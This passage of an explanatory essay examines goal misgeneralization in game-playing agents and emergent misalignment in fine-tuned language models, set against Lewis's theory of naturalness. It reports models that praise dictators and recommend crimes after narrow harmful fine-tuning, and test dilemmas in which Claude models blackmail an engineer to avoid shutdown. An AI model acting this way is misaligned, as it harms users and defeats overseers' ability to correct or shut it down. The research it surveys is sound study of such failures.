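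Two delivery robots could have networks that are identical except for the last layer. The shared layers represent both the colour and the position of every door, but the last layer gives a high score to blue doors in one robot and to the leftmost door in the other. A mutual nearest-neighbour test on the shared layers would give a perfect score of 1, every neuron in those layers would have the same function in both robots, and each robot's concepts would translate exactly into the other's. If the blue door was always the leftmost one in training, the robots would behave alike in every training corridor. If engineers then moved the blue door to the right, the first robot would still go to it, while the second would go to whichever door was now leftmost.

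## Which goals have networks learned when training left the choice open?

After the engineers rearrange the doors, two robots with exactly the same concepts can still go to different ones. To find out which goal a network has learned, researchers therefore train it in situations where two goals lead to the same behavior, then test it where they lead to different behavior. They have done this with agents that play simple games and, more recently, with language models.

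### Running right in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dealt skilfully with the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Further tests suggested that "move right" described the agents' goal better than "move to a tall wall", though no set of tests can rule out every other description.

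*CoinRun* (2023) reports results for a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved from its usual place, the agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels. A policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it by accident in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

A little variety in the coin's position during training changed how the agents behaved. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent then collected coins wherever they were.

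So even a few training cases that separate the two goals can determine which one the agent learns. When the coin is always at the end, the data can't explain why the agent learns "right" instead of "coin", but naturalness might. Lewis was sure that spatial relations are perfectly natural, so his ranking arguably favours "right". Langosco and colleagues suggest that "right" was easier to learn, either because the network's bias favours the features that goal uses or because that goal guides the agent more often than the coin does.

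A difference between two parts of each agent counts against naturalness as an explanation. The actor, which chose the moves, learned a direction, while the critic, which estimated future reward, relied on a location. Directions and locations are exactly as natural for the actor as for the critic, so the difference presumably comes from the two parts' different jobs.

Shah and colleagues' result seems to give naturalness more support. Their agent could have earned full reward in training with the rule "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise run to the end". Instead it learned the less gerrymandered rule "get the coin wherever it is". But networks that play such games are usually convolutional, so a detector that finds coins in the last fifth of a level will find them elsewhere with little or no further training. The architecture could therefore explain why the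 agent learned this rule.

It was harder to train agents out of relying on location in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at different points in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. As with the two-part code, a crude rule can persist if it is right often enough.

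In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The training data explain most of this behavior, because the agents had never encountered a useless key.

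### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives a different explanation for this apparent preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that the game shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent received it. As a result, the lines vanished about half the time, and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours, made the mazes smaller and removed the dead ends. A training run now took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

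The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the training mazes. Nearly all learned to find the yellow line, and most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the test used a green line instead of a red one, many of the same agents went to the line. If they had simply valued colour over shape, they would still have gone to the yellow gem, since green is no more yellow than red is.

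The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. On a screen, yellow consists of red and green together. Against a black background, this is what the two relevant grids contain:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible |
| yellow gem | visible | visible |
| red line | visible | invisible |
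| green line | invisible | visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel. If it relies on the green channel, it can't detect a red line, so when the choice is between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent detects both and goes to the line, as if it preferred shape.

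To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and tested whether they preferred a green line or a red line. Roughly half preferred each. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. That is good evidence for the explanation, but it leaves 44 per cent of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had also learned something about shape.

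This is the cleanest test so far of what decides between two goals that fit the same training. Both "yellow" and "line" fitted every training maze, and the architecture, optimiser and reward never changed. The researchers also measured skill separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and one that moved at random took 96, so they could easily tell a competent agent with an odd goal from a confused one. They also trained enough agents to see how much the outcome varied by chance.

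How natural yellow and lines are doesn't change between runs, so it can't explain why one agent went to the green line and another to the gem. At most it could explain what the agents had in common, which seems to have been reliance on brightness in a colour channel. That property matters in this game only because of how computers encode colour. The game has no light, so the channel is just a grid of numbers, whereas the green channel in a photograph would record a band of wavelengths, which is arguably a more natural property than being yellow.

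The seed set both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference. This hardly matters for the question about naturalness, because both are among the causes listed in the screening-off argument.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels and so allows more ways to solve the task. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. A laboratory that trains a single large model cannot tell from that one run whether its model is typical.

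### Agents with more than one goal in their past

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in a maze. Some agents were trained on one goal and others on two in succession, such as a red diamond and then a black cross. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

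The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. These agents had been trained with only one object at a time, so training had not rewarded them for consistent preferences.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the apparent result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute this to the biases of convolutional networks. But the agents that went to the yellow gem also had convolutional networks, and other researchers say such networks are biased towards texture. A difference in encoding seems a more likely explanation. Brown and Young's images were 128 pixels a side instead of 64, which presumably made shapes easier to distinguish. The goals in those images were red, blue or black, so unlike the yellow line,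 none appeared in two colour channels.

They also built a small mathematical model of how these preferences form. Each feature has a salience, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In the simplest version, training on an object raises the value of each of its features in proportion to the square of that feature's salience. Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, and training on a red cross gives it a value of 1. Shape then contributes 0.8 and colour 0.2, so the agent values a blue cross at 0.8 and a red ring at 0.2. The same rule applied to the delivery robot with two sensors, where position had three times the scale of colour and therefore nine times the weight.

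In the full version, training on one feature can also change the value of another. This version has 57 parameters, which all 298 agents share. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal, it could also predict the choices of agents with two.

The most salient feature was the shape of a cross, and it is hard to see why a cross would be more natural than a ring. This makes it hard to equate salience with naturalness, as a believer in naturalness might do because Brown and Young inferred salience from the agents' behaviour.

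An agent trained on one goal and then another continued to value features of the first goal even if the second lacked them. When the two goals had a feature in common, the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have, presumably because the shared feature already brought in most of the reward. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing, although a version of the model that ignored the order predicted the choices almost as well. Brown and Young used the same architecture for all the agents and trained each with a single seed, so we can't tell from their results how much depends on the architecture or the seed.

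### Emergent misalignment

A language model has a much longer training history than any of these agents. Developers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

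The examples fitted several rules, such as "write insecure code", "harm the user" and "act like a villain". To find out what mattered, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this removed most of the broad misbehaviour. The model had apparently generalised from the intention that the code implied rather than from the code itself. Nadaf gives the original rates of misbehaviour as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 preregistered questions.

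Bad examples from other subjects can have a larger effect than flawed code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on bad examples from four fields. Another language model judged 4 per cent of its answers to general questions misaligned after training on flawed code, 20 per cent after harmful medical advice and 25 per cent after harmful legal advice.

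There are reasons to be careful with such figures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely an artefact of response length.

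Nadaf's own experiments with a model with 14 billion weights did not reproduce the contrast between flawed code and course material. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the flawed code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the course material. If that result is typical of smaller models, intention may matter less than the original experiment suggested.

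Some of the damage may also come from further training of any kind, which may partly erase earlier training in good behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the answers with the most downvotes caused the largest amount of broad misbehaviour, but even training on those with the most upvotes caused some. The difference suggests that bad content adds to the effect.

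### The narrow rule and the general one

A model trained on harmful medical advice could learn to give harmful advice about everything, or to give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else. The narrow rule has the same "if this, otherwise that" structure as grue and the robot's mixed goal, and models tend to learn something closer to the general rule.

Soligo and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution in 2026. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the results, the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A penalty for departing from the original model suppressed the broad misbehaviour, but the misbehaviour spread after a small amount of training without the penalty.

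A calculation shows why the general solution might need a smaller change. Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer depends on two weights, *g*, which affects every question, and *m*, which affects only medical questions. Both start at zero. The training examples are all medical, and the model fits them perfectly when *g* + *m* = 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5, so the model's tendency to give harmful answers about history or cooking rises from 0 to 0.5. The total change, measured as the square root of *g*² + *m*², is 0.71. The narrow solution, with *g* = 0 and *m* = 1, would require a change of 1.

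If the training data also included good answers about history, *g* would have to be zero, and only the narrow solution would fit. Kaczér and colleagues tried this and several other ways to prevent the broad misbehaviour. In single runs, the model trained on harmful medical advice gave the following shares of misaligned answers.

| Addition to the training | General questions | Medical questions |
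|---|---|---|
| none | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| penalty for departing from the original model | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| artificial "evil" activity inside the network during training | 0.17% | 29.67% |
| an instruction to be an evil, malicious assistant | 9.75% | 52.47% |
| 5% more data, with selected good answers on other subjects | 1.48% | 52.35% |

The penalty applied to the medical examples, so in the simple calculation it would limit the sum of *g* and *m*. It weakened both kinds of misbehaviour, but the broad kind much more. The good answers on other subjects prevented most of the broad misbehaviour without improving the medical advice. Kaczér and colleagues had chosen answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, so these examples were especially good for separating the two rules.

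As in CoinRun, a small amount of the right data was enough to change what the network learned. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules when fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, but the choice of schedule made little difference. They found no run that fitted the advice as well as the others while causing clearly less misbehaviour elsewhere.

Nadaf found no flat direction to support the idea that networks learn the general solution because it lies in a broad basin, where the weights can change a lot without affecting the loss. The directions involved in broad misbehaviour were about seven times as steeply curved as comparable random directions. This may still fit with Soligo and colleagues' result, because if a small movement along a direction changes the model's behaviour a great deal, fine-tuning needs only a small change to the weights.

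Naturalness correctly predicts which rule is learned here, since "harmful" is surely less gerrymandered than "harmful if medical, otherwise helpful". The calculation with two weights makes the same prediction from the learner's bias alone, and it also explains why good answers on other subjects help. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case where the more gerrymandered rule needs the smaller change. The maze agents that relied on one colour channel come closer to such a case than any of the language model experiments.

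### What kind of category is bad character?

Besides giving harmful advice on new subjects, the models seemed to take on a bad character, which might be a natural kind in Boyd's sense, a cluster of traits with an underlying cause. A person who deliberately gives patients dangerous advice may well lie to friends too, because the same indifference to others causes both. If so, a network's generalisation from one behaviour to the other reflects a real division among agents.

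Nadaf found directions in the model's internal activity that could represent such a category before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after text describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after text describing the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from it. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, and the differences lay largely along the same few directions.

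Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Adding activity along the directions to a model without harmful fine-tuning caused misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of its answers. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. It shows that the fine-tuning used an existing category, but not where that category came from, which Nadaf leaves open.

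Some of what the models do fits a villain in a story better than a careless or dishonest person. Programmers who write insecure code, for example, don't usually praise dictators. Kaczér and colleagues mention that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences can also cause broad misbehaviour. It is hard to imagine why bad taste would go with malice in real people, though writers often give their villains strange tastes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a "toxic persona" feature that other researchers had found in a language model. The feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text, and researchers can strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour by changing the feature's activity.

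*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment changed what the models internally represented as true, well beyond the subject of the training. This is another difference from human bad character, since a malicious human adviser usually knows the truth and conceals it.

These findings favour a category taken from human text over a natural kind. They don't rule out the view that bad character is just a direction that is easy for the network to learn, because the text may have made it easy. A network that predicts millions of lines of dialogue does better if it can represent what sort of person is speaking, and a single internal change can then affect answers on every subject. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning shifts a general disposition that governs behaviour across many tasks.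 In terms of the screening-off argument, the human text affects the result through the weights from which fine-tuning starts.

But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. If that is right, some of the misbehaviour doesn't follow any category. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. So the model's earlier training and the particular fine-tuning examples both matter a good deal.

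Naturalness may play some role even where the evidence suggests that a model learned a category from human text, because much of that text is about real people. If real people's traits come in clusters, the clusters will appear in biographies, news reports and probably fiction. An experiment on a model trained on all of these can't easily separate the effect of people's actual traits from the effect of how people write about each other.

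### Does good behaviour spread as easily?

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. They worked mainly with older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the tests, with responses that always avoided the bad action. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

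The reasons may have worked as extra data. A response that merely avoids blackmail fits both the rule "act ethically" and the rule "avoid this particular temptation". A paragraph about honesty and other people's privacy is much more probable under the first rule. Training adjusts the model to predict every word of the response, so the paragraph helps to distinguish the two rules when the action alone can't.

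Conversations that looked less like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked better still. Three million tokens of them improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the tests, and the model also did better on a separate audit. The results depended on the quality of the advice. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each response to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

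Another experiment changed what the model had learned earlier and kept the later training the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well before giving it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved much less than a model given only the chat training, although the stories did not focus on blackmail or on situations like those in the tests. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Among the experiments on language models, this is the most direct evidence that earlier text influences what a model learns from the same later examples.

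Other training had only narrow effects. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) similarly reports that Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes that Kutasov and colleagues report therefore seem to depend on careful choices of training data.

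*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found a similar contrast outside Anthropic. Fine-tuning a model to play a character made it fluent in the role but changed little of what it represented as true, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations broadly.

This difference is hard to explain by naturalness. Good character seems at least as unified as bad character, so if naturalness makes training generalise, training in good behaviour should generalise at least as widely. The probability that the model already gives to the training examples may matter more. An assistant that behaves well in most conversations gives good answers a high probability, so more good examples produce little error and change the weights only slightly. Harmful answers change the weights much more because the model gives them a low probability.

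Experiments with an instruction to be an evil, malicious assistant support this explanation. The instruction makes harmful answers less surprising, and in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment it halved the broad misbehaviour while the model still learned to give harmful medical advice. Nadaf tested a similar instruction and found that it reduced the push towards broad misbehaviour in the first step of fine-tuning. But good and bad examples also differ in other ways, such as how varied they are and how much earlier training they contradict. None of these experiments matched the good and bad examples on the probability the model assigned them, so surprise is a plausible but untested explanation of why bad behaviour spreads more easily.

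## Does eligibility help to say what a trained network wants?

When an agent runs past a coin to the end of a level, one person may say it wants to reach the end, and another may say it wants the coin but is mistaken about where coins are. Lewis's notion of eligibility might settle this disagreement even if naturalness has no effect on gradient descent.

### Two interpreters and one agent

Suppose an agent is trained, as in CoinRun, with the coin always beside the right-hand wall, and it runs right in every level. One interpreter says the agent wants the coin and is certain that the coin is at the right-hand end, whatever the screen shows. The other says it wants to touch the right-hand wall and is certain that the wall is there.

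If each goal has a value of 10 and the agent has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the run, then under both interpretations running right has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and standing still has a value of 0. The two interpreters therefore predict the same behaviour in every level anyone could build.

| Level | If it wants the coin | If it wants the wall | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin and wall at the right-hand end | true belief, success | true belief, success | runs right |
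| coin on a ledge halfway, wall at the right-hand end | false belief, failure | true belief, success | runs right |
| coin and wall both at the left-hand end | false belief, failure | false belief, failure | runs right |

In the last level, we have to say that the agent is mistaken even if we think it wants the wall. We can avoid attributing an error to it only if we say that it wants to move right.

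By Lewis's standard of charity, an agent that has found thousands of coins at the right-hand end might reasonably expect the next one there. That expectation is much less reasonable when a coin is plainly visible on a ledge. The first interpreter can reply that the agent doesn't recognise coins on ledges, which also fits its behaviour. So charity makes the coin interpretation look strained, but the agent's behaviour doesn't refute it.

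### Planners and rewards

Once interpreters may ascribe errors of this kind, they have a very wide choice of goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem for machines that try to work out what people want from what they do. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy π is a rule that selects an action in every state. A pair fits the person if

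p(R) = π.

Every reward function fits the person's behaviour when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output the person's policy, π. More observation can't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. A wrong guess can also lead a helper to do badly. They cite a theorem that, whatever the helper does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

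Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple pairs doesn't solve this problem, because these four pairs also fit and are all about as simple as the intended one or simpler.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | follows π whatever the reward | zero everywhere | has no preferences |
| (p_g, R_π) | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | always does exactly what she wants |
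| (−p_g, −R_π) | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | always does what she likes least |
| (−p, −R) | the intended planner, applied to the opposite of the reward it receives | the opposite of the intended one | wants the reverse of what she seems to want |

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy takes 1,000,000 bits. An instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which yields the policy, might add 100 bits. Another 100 bits might turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards and add a reward function of zero. The resulting pair ascribes no preferences, yet it would take at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar short steps produce the two pairs with R_π. The pair with the opposite reward needs only two minus signs, which cancel.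 Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much, because a planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

This proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible length. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is longer, and they support this with informal arguments. One concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to include how far each such choice departs from what the person wants, whereas the policy contains only the choices.

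The conjecture is plausible, but these arguments don't establish it, because the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complex as a person's. Physicists face a similar choice, since a "law" that lists every event also fits all their observations, but they don't usually conclude that simplicity is useless. Small differences in length can also matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, as in the usual formal version of Occam's razor, a difference of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as another.

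However, a change of programming language can reverse differences this small. The trick that gave the mixed goal a one-digit program works just as well for the intended pair, as Armstrong and Mindermann concede, and for the opposite pair. A preference for short programs therefore can't select the right pair until someone has chosen a language.

They conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

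### What Lewis can add

Lewis's principles of charity are assumptions of this kind. They exclude a person who acts regardless of her preferences, or who reliably does what she likes least, because neither is reasonable. That leaves only one of the four pairs, the one in which she always does what she wants.

Eligibility counts against that pair. Its reward function, treated as the content of a desire, is a desire for whatever she would actually do. Defining this in terms of perfectly natural properties would require describing her whole brain or listing her choices in every situation. Lewis can therefore reject all four pairs, but he needs both principles. Eligibility alone hardly distinguishes wanting something from wanting its opposite, since the two contents differ by a single "not".

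He escapes the result only by adding assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann say anyone must, and his assumptions work less well for simple agents. For the agent in the game, "doing what π does" amounts to moving right, apart from the jumps. Eligibility arguably favours such spatial goals, so here it supports the pair it counted against in the human case. "It wants to move right" may well be the best description of this agent, but neither interpreter describes it that way. The coin and the wall are both patterns in a computer's memory and on its screen, and nobody knows how to define either pattern in terms of mass and charge.

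### Eligibility by which standard?

Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, separates the structure of Lewis's theory from his decision to start with physics. Given any language L, each property is scored by the length of its shortest definition in L. An interpretation's total is the sum of the scores of everything it assigns, and this total is weighed against how well the interpretation fits. Each choice of L gives its own ranking of interpretations, and so its own account of what words refer to.

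Lewis chose the language of the perfectly natural properties, and Williams also considers ordinary English. He doesn't discuss neural networks, but his scheme can be extended to them by letting L consist of the features that a network itself computes. Suppose that an imaginary network has separate features for yellow, round, small and the right-hand wall. Counting connectives, as in Williams's toy measure, gives these scores:

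| Language L | Coin | Right-hand wall | More eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| fundamental physics | unknown | unknown | nobody can say |
| English | 0 ("coin") | 1 ("on the right and a wall") | coin |
| the imaginary network's features | 2 ("yellow and round and small") | 0 | wall |

The two interpreters can therefore both appeal to eligibility and still disagree, unless something makes one choice of L correct.

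Williams compares two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy measures the length of definitions from the natural properties, as Lewis does. Cate first pairs each thing in the universe with some other thing, then measures the length of definitions from the correspondingly shuffled properties. By Cate's standard, a name refers to something other than its usual bearer. The meanings of predicates shift to match, so Sandy and Cate agree about the conditions under which each whole sentence is true.

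Williams draws on the philosopher Hartry Field, who argued that if only the truth conditions of whole sentences matter, the choice between such theories is a convention, like driving on the left. Some conventions are still worse than others. A country that switched sides at midday, for example, would have more accidents. Cate's theory similarly seems perverse because it is so complicated. But measuring how complicated it is requires a language, and Cate could propose the shuffled one. Sider offers a way out of this circle, because he holds that it is objectively better to think in terms that match the structure of the world. If he is right, fundamental physics has a stronger claim to be L than any human language or any network's features. But physics is also the choice of L that gives no usable verdict about coins and walls.

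### English or the network's own features?

Williams calls a choice of L parochial if it reflects the interests of a particular group, and lists several objections to choosing English. Some of these objections also apply to a network's features.

| Objection to English | Does it apply to the network's features? |
|---|---|
| The list of basic terms is arbitrary, since French would do as well. | Partly. The features belong to the subject, but different methods find different ones. |
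| French speakers might apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than "green", yet English would pull its meaning towards green. | No. The network's own boundaries are the standard. |
| Creatures in an alien world could talk about things for which English has no words. | No. Each subject brings its own terms. |
| English includes "refers" and "believes", so a theory of reference based on it is circular. | Yes, in another form. |
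| The standard predicts too little. | Yes. |

Interpreting a network by its own features works best where English is too narrow. Suppose that the delivery robot treats some turquoise doors as blue. An interpreter who uses English would tend to describe its goal as "reach the blue door", which leaves out the turquoise doors, while one who uses the robot's features would include them. But if the standard differs from network to network, "wants" no longer stands for the same relation in all of them. Two robots with the same dispositions could count as having different goals because they store colour differently.

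Circularity arises because the terms of L must already mean something. The imaginary network's features had English labels, but a real network contains only numbers. A feature that was active near the coin in training was also active near the wall, so what it represents is unclear, as with cats and sofas. An experimenter can describe the feature without circularity by listing the images that activate it, but this gives L terms for patterns in images, and someone still has to say which objects those patterns stand for.

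The last objection is that a parochial standard makes few predictions. Newton's use of "mass" fits both rest mass and what physicists now call relativistic mass, which also includes kinetic energy. If rest mass is the more natural, Lewis's theory predicts that Newton was talking about rest mass. With English as L, the theory predicts only that "mass" refers to mass. A network's features can be just as unhelpful. If a single feature in the delivery robot detected the door that satisfies the mixed goal, that goal would score 0 and be as eligible as any other. Williams accepts a similar result for English, where "grue" becomes as eligible as "green" once philosophers have added the word, because he thinks people's use of colour words rules out "grue". But the robot can't travel corridors longer than its battery allows, so it has no behaviour there that could rule out the gerrymandered goal.

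Williams suggests repairing English by removing words for meaning and belief, adding neighbouring terms where a distinction such as "green" is arbitrary, and dropping confused terms. The result is still a list with no deep principle behind it. Williams explains that whether this matters depends on what the theory is for. Chemists would reject a bare list as an account of valence, because valence explains how atoms combine. If a network's goal likewise explains its behaviour, an arbitrary standard can't determine the goal, but such a standard may be good enough if talk of goals is only a convenient summary.

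### Natural properties outside physics

A Lewisian who wants an objective standard could look beyond fundamental physics. According to macronaturalism, some properties studied by geology, biology or ecology are perfectly natural, because genuine similarities, laws and causes occur at those scales too. Definitions would then be much shorter, and "alive" might not need one.

Williams thinks this view has metaphysical consequences that are hard to accept. Lewis's followers expect perfectly natural properties to vary independently of one another. If being a tiger were one of them, two animals should be able to match atom for atom although only one was a tiger. The vague boundaries of species would also become vagueness in the world itself. Williams therefore mentions a weaker version that simply lists the vocabulary of physics, chemistry and biology as L, without claiming that its terms are perfectly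 natural. Neither version would help the two interpreters much, because coins and walls are artefacts and their definitions would still be long.

Another possibility is to treat "more natural than" as basic and give up measuring definitions. People do seem surer that green is more natural than grue than they are of any definition of green. But an interpretation assigns many contents at once, and a ranking of single properties may not yield a ranking of interpretations. Williams shows this with three words, and the same thing can happen with a desire, a belief and an intention. Suppose that three interpretations rank as follows:

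| Content | Most natural | Middle | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| desire | A | B | C |
| belief | B | C | A |
| intention | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three contents, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Lewis could break such a cycle by adding up the lengths of definitions, but someone who has only comparisons has no quantities to add up.

### Can naturalness overrule a subject?

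Even with an agreed standard, a Lewisian has to say how much naturalness counts. Chalmers distinguishes two views in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. On weak magnetism, naturalness matters only where it is part of what speakers believe about a subject. For example, people think of gold as a single kind of stuff, so once they know the chemistry, they judge that "gold" excludes fool's gold. On strong magnetism, naturalness helps fix reference whatever speakers think.

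Chalmers then asks whether naturalness can override the judgements of speakers who know all the relevant facts and have thought carefully. If it can, people might be badly wrong about the borders of Europe, because "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle. If it can't, the referent that naturalness favours is always the one those speakers would pick anyway, and strong magnetism seems to add nothing.

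A Lewisian can reply that naturalness only breaks ties between interpretations, and that Putnam's argument shows such ties exist. Chalmers finds this odd, because naturalness would then need to fix the reference of only one word, "natural", and the speakers' own theories could fix the reference of the others. He is more sympathetic to a limited role for naturalness where a subject's dispositions are irrational or don't cover the case, as when someone faces sums too large to add.

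The agent in the game has no theory of its goals and makes no judgements about cases, so weak magnetism doesn't apply to it. A language model can answer questions about what it wants, but its answers are further behaviour to interpret. Chalmers's limited role looks more promising, since a network's dispositions also leave some cases unsettled. But letting naturalness correct irrational dispositions would beg the question here, because an interpreter has to know the agent's goal before deciding that a disposition is irrational. Running past the coin is irrational if the agent wants the coin, but rational if it wants the wall.

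A simple formula makes the question of strength clearer:

score = fit − w × length of definition.

Lewis never gave a value for w. If w is large, naturalness could outweigh a lot of behaviour, and the robot's goal might be "blue" even if the robot regularly went elsewhere. Jared Warren, one of the philosophers who raised the access problem, grants for the sake of argument that some properties are more natural than others. But he argues that the supposed force of magnetism is arbitrarily weak, and that the best explanation for this is that no such force exists. In the formula, w would be smaller than any positive number. Lewis's example of the person who quadds for fun suggests why someone might think this.

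This problem affects the tie-breaking view least, because when two interpretations fit equally well, any positive w selects the same one. The two interpreters' readings fit equally well if fit means predicting conduct. If fit also includes how reasonable the agent's beliefs are, the coin interpretation already fits worse. Schwarz, in *Reference Magnetism*, asks what would be wrong with leaving meaning indeterminate where the facts about use don't settle it. Most people would find widespread indeterminacy hard to accept for words. It is easier to accept that nothing decides between two descriptions of an agent in a video game.

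### What still depends on the choice

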